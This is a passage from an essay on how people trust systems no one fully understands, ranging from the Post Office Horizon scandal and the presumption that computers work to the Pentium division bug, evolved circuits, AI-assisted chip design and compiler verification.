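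The Horizon case therefore involved two failures. The first was that nobody understood the whole system, which is why the Dalmellington bug went unrecognized for five years. The second was that people withheld or denied what they did know, as with Callendar Square. More engineers might have fixed the first without affecting the second. The second mattered more for a fair trial. A court could do without an explanation of each bug, but it needed to know that Horizon had produced false losses before, that its makers kept finding new faults, and that nobody could rule out another.

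The Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses that were not real. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of Legacy Horizon. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, had assumed that the current version was much more robust, but wrote that this assumption might no longer be wholly justified, given evidence from Fujitsu and subpostmasters.

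The 2025 volume mainly covers the victims and their compensation, so it gives these findings without the full reasoning. As of November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published no other volume. It plans to release the rest together, after giving the people it criticizes a chance to respond.

The High Court had reached a similar view of the software six years earlier. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge, Fraser, found Legacy Horizon "not remotely robust" and its successor only slightly better. *Denialism* (Marshall, 2020) quotes Fraser comparing the Post Office's case to maintaining that the earth is flat.

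### The presumption that computers work

English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer evidence out of criminal trials unless it met certain technical requirements. The Law Gazette reports concern that prosecutions might fail on these technicalities alone, and writes that the Post Office "got its way" when the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. After Parliament abolished the section, the courts returned to an older rule. They presume that a machine was in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*).

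A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but the evidence against it was in Fujitsu's error logs, and a subpostmaster could see only that the figures were wrong.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In its press release, the ministry blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court. It accepted that a change might put more of the burden on whoever supplies computer evidence.

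The ministry's explanation fits the Callendar Square bug, where honest disclosure would have given defendants the evidence they needed. It doesn't fit the Dalmellington bug before October 2015, because Fujitsu could not disclose a fault it had not recognized. The presumption does the most harm when nobody understands the fault, because the defendant then has to produce evidence that no one has.

The presumption was still in place when the House of Lords debated it on 10 March 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* that would bring back section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE also wanted requirements that computer evidence would have to meet (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and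 Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament also records his account of a letter from the minister, which said that parties in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. Arbuthnot added that criminal justice in such countries had not stopped working.

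Changing the rules may not be enough. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, record that members agreed the rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). Computer evidence was not on the agenda, but the presumption about computers is also common law. If the same limit applies, the committee could require prosecutors to disclose more, but only Parliament or the higher courts could remove the presumption.

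Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and is now causing similar trouble. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The first appeal against a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

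### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

Worden thought the banks' systems suffered from a "corporate amnesia" that Horizon had avoided. Peter Naur had explained how such amnesia arises in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), where he argued that the main product of programming is a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. The code and documents are by-products that omit much of the theory.

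According to Naur, programmers who have the theory can do three things they could not do from the documents alone. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world it deals with. They can justify why each part is as it is, and that justification ultimately rests on their judgement. They can also see which existing feature a requested change most resembles, and so where it belongs.

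Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, full documentation with long discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group.

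Even so, several of the second group's proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. Instead, they relied on patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that the many additions had made it ineffective.

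Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. People discover this when they need to change it. Naur thought nobody could rebuild a theory from documents alone, and that a new team would often do better to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

Naur drew this strong conclusion from a couple of projects he knew personally, and he measured nothing. The second group may have been less skilled. Fujitsu's three-day diagnosis in 2013 also shows that maintainers can sometimes find the cause of a fault quickly once they have the symptoms. But this takes less understanding than Naur had in mind, because an engineer can trace one wrong figure through the code without knowing the reasons for the design, whereas someone who adds a feature has to know which parts of the existing design matter. Naur's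 argument is therefore more convincing about whether a program stays reliable as people change it than about a program that everyone leaves alone.

### A flight plan that stopped two computers

The failure of Britain's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 is a useful contrast, because nobody denied that it happened. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, used a program that extracted the part of each flight plan's route that crossed British airspace. That morning the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and shut down. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent review, which published its final report in November 2024.

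The plan contained the route in two forms, the one the airline had filed and a longer list of every point on the way. To find where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the program took the exit point from the long list and looked for it in the filed route. Airlines do not have to name that point, and this one had not. The program was designed to then try each later point on the long list until one matched. It came to Deauville in Normandy, which has the code DVL. The filed route did not include Deauville, but it did include Devils Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The program therefore placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace in North Dakota, earlier on the route than its entry.

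The program could not interpret this, so it stopped to avoid sending controllers wrong information. The backup computer took over, read the same plan with the same software and stopped too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

The system had handled about 15 million plans since 2018 without this failure. That record gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below 1 in 5 million. But at roughly 8,000 plans a day, a rate of 1 in 5 million would still mean a failure about every 20 months.

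Engineers restored the system about six hours after it failed. Staff on site tried the usual restarts, which did not help. A more senior engineer, who was on call at home because it was a bank holiday, could not do the full restart remotely and needed about an hour and a half to travel in. Nobody asked the manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure. Its specialists knew how to read the detailed logs and used them to identify the flight plan.

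So somebody at another company did understand the program, but before calling that company, NATS staff spent hours on steps that could not have worked. The problem was still much easier to deal with than Horizon's because the program stopped suddenly and everyone could see that the computers had failed, whereas a false shortfall looked like an ordinary loss of cash.

### AI models that read old code

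In 2026, organizations gained another way to examine inherited code. In February, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and many people had already tested. One was in Ghostscript, a document-processing program. Claude looked through the code's change history and found a change in which a programmer had added a missing safety check. It then searched for other places that called the same function and found one without the check. Nobody had found it over the years, although a careful maintainer might have done so in the same way.

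In April Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for reviewing their code for security. Like the Dalmellington bug, it arose from an interaction. The code that handles network messages lacked a check, which seemed harmless, and contained a dangerous step that ordinary messages could never reach. Because the check was missing, a message with a suitably extreme number in it could reach that step, so a stranger could crash the machine over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

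These discoveries show that gaps in understanding had remained despite long use and public review, and that a machine could find some of them cheaply enough to make looking everywhere practical. The evidence is good because, if the model's explanation of such a flaw is correct, an engineer can demonstrate the flaw by sending the message and watching the program crash.

Models can also explain what old code does when nobody has reported a fault. Morgan Stanley told *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that its AI tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain English descriptions that programmers could use to write replacements. The bank estimated that this had saved 280,000 hours of work. In February 2026 Anthropic promoted Claude for similar work on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use, and said that Claude could trace how the parts depend on each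 other and document procedures that nobody remembered. Both companies had reasons to advertise their success, and the hours saved don't show whether the descriptions were right.

Such descriptions are harder to check than a crash. Suppose a model's description of a pension program includes the claims that it rounds certain payments down and that the rounding follows a regulation from 1987. An engineer can test the first claim by running the program on a few payments. But if the programmer left no note, the code would look the same whether the reason was a regulation, a customer's request or a mistake. The second claim can then only be a guess, though it may read as smoothly as the first. An engineer who wants to change the rounding needs to know the reason for it, which is the knowledge Naur thought documents leave out. To find it, the engineer would have to look for the regulation or talk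 to someone who worked on pensions at the time.

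## Computer chips designed by software

Horizon's engineers could have read all of its code given enough time, but nobody could examine every part of a modern chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, and a person who looked at one every second would need about 6,600 years to see them all. Chip designers deliberately stopped reading their finished designs decades ago and built programs to check the detail that other programs produce.

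### From written description to layout

A digital chip starts as text that engineers write in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like a programming language but describes circuits. The text lists the chip's registers, which each hold a number, and specifies how those numbers change at every tick of the chip's clock. For example, one line might set a register called "total" to the sum of two other registers at each tick.

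A program then performs logic synthesis, which turns the text into a network of gates, tiny circuits that each compute something simple, such as whether two inputs are both 1. The line about "total" may become several hundred gates. The program picks gates from the factory's catalogue and rearranges them to save space, time or power, so the network may look nothing like what an engineer would have drawn. Other programs then give each gate a position on the chip (placement) and run wires between the gates through several layers of metal (routing). The result is a file of shapes for the factory to print on silicon.

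Engineers review each other's descriptions line by line, but they examine the gate network that synthesis produces only when a report shows a problem, such as a signal that arrives too late for the next tick. Nobody checks the shapes in the layout one by one. Engineers do understand the description, how the tools respond to different styles of description, and the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the time each gate takes to respond. The factory bases these rules on measurements of test chips, and programs check the whole layout against the rules.

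### Simulation and equivalence checking

Before manufacture, engineers run the description in a simulator and compare the results with those of a separately written model. They cannot test every possible input. Two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 combinations, about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

To find out whether synthesis has preserved the meaning of the description, engineers use formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same output for every input. Suppose the description specifies "*a* and (*b* or *c*)" and the synthesis program has produced "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)". The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and connects their outputs to an extra gate, which gives 1 only if the outputs differ. A program called a solver searches for an input that makes this gate give 1. It can rule out many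 inputs in one step. When *a* is 0, for example, both circuits give 0 whatever *b* and *c* are, which rules out half the inputs. If the solver proves that no input makes the gate give 1, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds one that does, engineers can try that input in the simulator.

A chip also has memory, so its output depends on what happened earlier. Synthesis usually keeps the registers of the original description, so the checker can match each one to its counterpart in the synthesized circuit. For each pair, it proves that the gates feeding the two registers compute the same next value from the same current values. If both circuits start in the same state and always take the same next step, they never diverge. The method sometimes fails on large multipliers, because the two versions may share so little internal structure that the solver runs out of time.

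Engineers don't have to trust the synthesis program, because this check would reveal its mistakes as mismatches. They still have to trust the checker, which is usually a large commercial program, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof verified by a small program. The check also covers only the step from description to gates, and the description itself may be wrong.

### The Pentium division bug

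In 1993 Intel released the Pentium, a processor that divided numbers faster than its predecessor. The slow part of long division is working out each digit of the answer. The Pentium worked in base four and looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the remainder and of the divisor. The digits ran from −2 to 2, and the negative ones let a later step correct a guess that was slightly too high, just as 29 can be written as three tens minus one. But five entries held 0 instead of 2, and the method can't recover from a guess that is far too low.

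Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips under a microscope, read the pattern of transistors in the table. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) reports that 16 entries were missing, though 11 of the omissions have no effect. He traces the fault to how the table worked with the Pentium's adder. To save time, the adder kept its carries separate instead of adding them in at once, so the remainder used for the lookup could be slightly too low, and the lookup could land one row below the right one. Specialists knew this effect well at the time, and the table's makers had to allow for it when they set the borders between the table's regions. They moved the top border down when they should have left it where it was.

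Intel instead said that a script had omitted a few entries while loading the table into the circuit. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article from December 1994, also says the entries were inadvertently omitted when Intel implemented the table. If Intel was right, the circuit differed from a correct table, and an equivalence check between the two would have caught the mistake. If Shirriff is right, the circuit matched a table that was itself wrong, and only a comparison with the mathematics of division could have caught the mistake. Shirriff has the better case, because the missing entries follow the line that this mathematical slip would produce, and a copying error would be unlikely to omit exactly those entries.

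Tests missed the fault mainly because only about 1 in 9 billion random divisions triggers it. A billion random tests would have had about a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required 27 billion. Running that many on a simulated chip would take many thousands of times longer than on a real one. Testers also try to exercise every part of a circuit, but no particular transistor corresponded to a missing entry. Intel used a program called Espresso to compress such tables, and the Pentium's 2,048 entries took up only 112 rows of transistors. Many rows covered several entries, so an engineer who inspected the circuit would not have seen gaps where entries were missing.

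Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor studying prime numbers, noticed errors in his calculations. He found that three Pentiums gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while older computers gave the right one. Intel's support staff dismissed him, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and CNN eventually covered the story.

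Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 random divisions a day. IBM, which had a competing processor, calculated that the error could affect customers every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, because only Nicely seems to have noticed the bug in real work. In December, Intel nevertheless agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

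By then Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, had worked out the cause from a list of wrong answers. The pattern of errors suggested a base-four method, and their rarity suggested an adder that kept its carries separate. Without seeing Intel's design, Coe built a simulation that made the same mistakes as the Pentium, and he identified the faulty table entries. Intel's engineers also used their understanding of the method in the repair. They filled all the unused entries with 2, so a lookup could no longer hit an empty one by mistake. This also removed the jagged border between regions, so the new table needed about a third fewer rows of transistors.

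After the recall, chip companies had a strong reason to pay for proofs. In 1995 the logicians J Moore and Matt Kaufmann worked with Tom Lynch of AMD, Intel's main rival, to produce a machine-checked proof that the division routine in AMD's K5 processor was correct. Intel expanded its own work on formal methods, and in 2009 its engineers reported that proof had replaced most simulation for the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions. Arithmetic suits this approach because its specification is short. A correct quotient is the exact mathematical answer rounded in a stated way, and a person can check that statement without knowing anything about tables or adders. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found growing use of formal methods across the industry.

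### How many chips work the first time

Nobody has a specification for a whole chip that is as short as the definition of division. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, regularly surveys engineers about how they check their work. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) drew on 604 participants, 320 of them working on custom chips. Checking the design took roughly half of project time, and most projects were late. Only 5% of the respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version had succeeded, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022.

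The size of the fall is uncertain. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the figures for 2020 and 2022 are not strictly comparable with later ones. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but if all 320 chip respondents answered the question, 5% is only 16 people, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points. Many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells tools for checking chips, so it benefits if customers are worried.

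A failed first version seldom reaches customers. Engineers test the prototypes, find the faults, change the design and have the factory make another batch, which can take months and cost millions of dollars. Prototypes run much faster than simulations, so they expose combinations of events that the simulations were too slow to reach. The chips that customers receive are therefore much more reliable than the first versions.

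Ordinary logic errors remain a major reason for these extra rounds, but respondents also reported problems with power, timing, security and the software built into the chip. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail when its parts interact under real operating conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal proof succeeds. Different teams often own these parts, and some of their conflicting assumptions were never written down. Such failures come from gaps in understanding of how modules work together, and they occur even though chipmakers have better checking tools than almost any other industry.

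### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Engineers can divide a chip into modules only because they restrict what its transistors do. A gate's voltage passes through intermediate values as it switches from 0 to 1. The chip's clock gives each gate time to settle before another part of the chip uses the result, so designers can ignore those values and think only in 0s and 1s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer designed without these restrictions.

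He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. The circuit occupied a corner of 10 by 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits of settings. It had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This was hard because the circuit had no clock or other timing parts. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second.

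A computer began with 50 random settings. It loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the output. It then made 50 new settings by combining and slightly altering the old ones, favouring those with high scores. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials, over two to three weeks without needing supervision. By the end, the best circuit did the job without visible error.

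Thompson then searched for cells that he could hold at a constant value without harming the circuit, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these 32 had no path of connections to the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which a digital designer would normally ignore.

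The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C seen during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best circuit into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another of the final 50 circuits was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

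By 1999 Thompson and a colleague had explained much of the circuit, but not how it measured time. It chose its output within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ended, although they could detect no activity inside it during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon. They established that each pulse returned the circuit to the same stable state, which made it very unlikely to malfunction suddenly after months of normal operation. Even this partial understanding gave a reason for confidence that the half-second tests could not have provided.

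This circuit depended on the chip, its location and the room's temperature, much as the rolling wheel depended on its starting position. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. This would probably make the circuits tolerate more variation, but only in the conditions someone had thought to vary.

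### Radio chips that resemble QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has used AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radar. Besides transistors, these chips need metal structures that guide, combine or radiate waves. Designers usually choose a familiar arrangement and then adjust its dimensions, according to the group's 2023 paper *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*.

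The Princeton method starts from the behaviour the designer wants. It divides the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares has 2^256 possible patterns, about 10^77. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated patterns until it could quickly predict how a new pattern would affect radio waves. A search program used these predictions to find promising candidates, which a slower, more exact electromagnetic simulation then checked.

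The group also had chips made and measured them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports on Sengupta's June 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*. One amplifier's layout looked like an arbitrary pattern or a QR code, and the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The comparison is Sengupta's own, but measurements on manufactured chips are much better evidence than simulation alone.

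"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. This is true only of some kinds of understanding. Engineers know the laws that govern the waves, and they can predict what a pattern will do by simulating it, which was impossible with Thompson's circuit. But they cannot point to one patch of metal and explain what it contributes, or tell by looking which squares to change for a different frequency. If the factory switched to a thicker metal, they would have to run the search again and check the new pattern, but they could do it. The lack of an explanation therefore matters less than it did for the makers of Fogbank, who had no simulation and no cheap way to run more trials.

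Sengupta has said that the programs also sometimes produce faulty arrangements, and that human designers still have to correct their mistakes. Those designers can use simulations or measurements to recognize a bad result, even when they can't explain why a good design works.

### AI in the ordinary design process

In 2021, Google researchers described an AI placement program, later named AlphaChip, in *Nature*. The program positioned a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time, and learned from a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used it for its own AI processors.

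Other specialists disputed how good AlphaChip was. In 2023 a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and an older search technique called simulated annealing generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the original method required and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated, published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand. Outsiders could not repeat the main comparison because the designs of Google's processors are secret.

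Neither side's case implies that Google's chips compute wrong answers. Placement affects a chip's speed, size and power use, but not which gates connect to which, and the usual programs check the finished layout whatever method placed the blocks. An unexplained method is safer at this step than at most others, because a poor result wastes money or makes the chip perform worse, and the checks for correctness remain the same. AlphaChip's creators have since founded a company, Ricursive, which investors valued at $4 billion, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

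AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, changed the description itself. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. For a future Google processor, it proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Like Thompson's experiment, this was a form of evolution, but the result was a short piece of Verilog that engineers could read. Google's chip designers confirmed that the changed circuit computed the same results. The gain was modest because the ordinary synthesis tools independently found the same saving later in the process.

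In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent that took 12 hours to turn a 219-word document into a processor layout ready for manufacture. The processor was designed to run at 1.48 GHz, and they compare its benchmark score to that of a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The speed and score come from simulation and timing analysis. The agent also wrote the tests, which makes them a weaker independent check, because if it misread the document, it could build the same mistake into both the processor and the tests.

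*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) went further by running its processor on an FPGA. A person set goals, suggested broad directions such as executing several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents wrote and changed the processor's description. The recorded evaluations included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA versions and 4 runs on the physical board. The board runs tested the logic in hardware, but a custom chip made from the same description would still need its own timing and layout checks.

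Agents have also started designing radio chips. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, with some human help, to operate standard engineering software and design a transmitter for very high frequencies. A radio engineer would recognize the types of parts it uses, such as an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna, so the design is easier to explain than Princeton's patterns. Its performance figures come from detailed simulations of the circuit that include the unwanted electrical effects of its layout.

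Suppliers are turning such experiments into products. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, announced seven specialized agents in September and planned a general release by the end of the year. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond the trial stage to check designs, most often to find the causes of faults and write tests. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into that work.

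The agents still often fail harder tests. On a benchmark released by Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent, powered by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each of which ran from a specification to a finished layout. Separate programs then tested what each circuit did, checked its layout and estimated its behaviour with the electrical effects of the wiring included. Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones passed. The agents struggled when choices at one stage caused problems at another, lost working versions while trying to improve them, and often could not repair a fault even after it had been diagnosed.

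## Compiled code nobody reads and proofs that it is correct

Programmers stopped reading what their tools produce long before chip designers did. A processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program, each encoded as a pattern of bits called machine code. People write in languages such as C instead, and a compiler translates their text into machine code. When IBM released a Fortran compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that it could match what they wrote by hand. Most programmers today never look at the machine code they deliver.

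### How a compiler rewrites a program

A compiler first turns a program's source code into a list of simple operations. It then runs a long series of optimizations that each rewrite the list to make the program faster or smaller. One might copy a short function into every place that calls it, and another might move a calculation out of a loop if the answer is the same every time. Finally, the compiler picks machine instructions and decides which values to keep in the processor's registers.

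Compiled code can be hard for a programmer to match to the original program. Division is slow on most processors, so when a program divides an unsigned 32-bit number by 10, a compiler typically multiplies it by 3,435,973,837 and drops the last 35 bits of the product. This works because dropping 35 bits divides by 2^35, and 3,435,973,837 is almost exactly a tenth of 2^35.

Compiler engineers understand each of these tricks on its own. Nobody knows in advance how a hundred of them together will change a particular program, but an engineer can print the program after each optimization and find which one introduced a fault. Hardly anyone needs to understand a piece of machine code, but those who do can usually manage it with some effort.

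### What it means to behave the same

An optimization must not change what a program does, and it takes some care to say what that means. Suppose a programmer has written x*2/2. Replacing this with x saves two operations and looks harmless. But if the computer does the arithmetic on unsigned 8-bit numbers, they can hold only the values 0 to 255, and a larger result wraps round by losing 256. When x is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 144, and half of 144 is 72. The replacement would give 200. It gives the wrong answer for every x from 128 upwards, half of all the possible values. (C widens 8-bit numbers before calculating with them, so there the trouble starts with larger types. An unsigned 32-bit x usually goes wrong from about 2.1 billion.)

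The C standard requires unsigned numbers to wrap round when they overflow, but it leaves overflow undefined for signed numbers, which can be negative. A program that overflows a signed number may therefore do anything. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127. When x is 50, x*2/2 and x both give 50. When x is 100, doubling it overflows, so any result is acceptable, including 100. Replacing x*2/2 with x is therefore correct for signed numbers but wrong for unsigned ones.

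A compiler is correct if the compiled program gives a result that the language allows on every input for which the original program has a defined result. A correct compiler can still make a program unsafe in ways that surprise programmers. A C programmer worried about overflow might test whether x + 1 is less than x. For signed numbers that can be true only after an overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined, so the compiler may delete the test and still follow the standard.

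A solver can check a replacement much as it checks a circuit after synthesis. Nuno Lopes and colleagues built Alive2, which does this for LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share. Alive2 turns the code before and after an optimization into formulas, and a solver looks for an input on which the original is defined and the two results differ. The solver finds such an input for the unsigned x*2/2, such as 200, and proves that none exists for the signed version.

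In 2021 Lopes and colleagues reported that running Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite uncovered 47 new bugs. Their work also led to eight changes to the manual that defines LLVM's internal language, so some of the problems were in how the code's meaning was defined. Alive2 checks one translation at a time, so nobody has to trust the optimizer that produced it. But it checks loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss bugs that appear later.

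### How often compilers are wrong

A decade earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had measured the problem by testing what compilers produced. Their program, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each program should give the same results with any correct compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared a number calculated from the final values of the variables. When the numbers differed, the compilers in the minority were usually wrong.

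In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading free compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. The silent errors are worse, because the programmer gets no warning and can find nothing wrong in the source. Compilers can share a mistake, but the researchers never saw a majority produce the same wrong result.

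These counts don't measure how likely a compiler is to break an ordinary program. Csmith combines features of C in ways that people rarely do, and compilers are tested most heavily on the kind of code people write. When a program goes wrong, the fault is still more likely to be in the program than in the compiler.

CompCert, a C compiler built by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, was unusual among the compilers in the study in having a machine-checked proof. It was one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof shows that each construct of the language translates correctly and extends this step by step to whole programs. For some difficult jobs, such as assigning values to registers, an unproved program suggests an answer and a proved checker accepts or rejects it.

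*A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) recounts that the Csmith researchers found bugs in the optimizing stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, even after searching for about six years of processor time.

They did find faults in earlier versions, all outside what the proof covered. Some were in the unproved first stage, which reads the C text. Another came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, where the minimum is −32,768. The description set no limit on the field's size, so the proof succeeded even though no PowerPC could carry out the instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected it.

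John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, has described two ways to gain confidence in CompCert. One is to examine the details, including whether the formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. The other is to compare CompCert's output with that of other compilers. The PowerPC fault is a good reason to do both.

### Code that programs found by searching

An ordinary optimization applies a rule that someone wrote and could explain. In 1987 the computer scientist Alexia Massalin described a program called the superoptimizer that used no such rules. It tried every sequence of one machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it found one that gave the right answers on a set of test inputs. If that sequence is correct, no shorter sequence would work. Passing the tests did not prove the sequence correct, so a person still had to inspect it.

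One result computes the sign of a number x: 1 if x is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. People usually write this with conditional jumps. The superoptimizer found four instructions without any, and they work through the carry, a single bit that the processor sets when a result doesn't fit in a register:

1. Double x. This pushes the top bit of x into the carry, so the carry is 1 if x was negative.
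2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry as well. The register now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero. This sets the carry to 1 unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

The last step gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x, and 0 for zero. Few programmers would have thought of this, but anyone can work through it by hand.

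Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, searched far larger spaces with a neural network that learned from rewards. It built short sorting routines one instruction at a time and scored them on efficiency and on whether they sorted test sequences correctly. Its routine for three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% on short lists and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. LLVM's maintainers added the new routines to the standard C++ library.

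The missing instruction in the three-number routine had a simple explanation. The old routine at one point took the smallest of three values, A, B and C, but an earlier step had already made sure that B was no larger than C, so taking the smaller of A and B was enough. The researchers translated the machine code back into C++ that the library's maintainers could read. Cassio Neri, a programmer, soon published a three-number routine that was even shorter and faster.

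People can also check such routines completely, because the behavior of a routine that only compares and moves numbers depends on their order, not their size. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541, so a test can cover every case.

Both searches produced code that no person had thought of, but people could explain it afterwards because the sequences are short and the processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does. The evolved circuit that distinguished two tones was also small, but its parts interacted through physical effects that no manual described.

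### A fault that the source code does not contain

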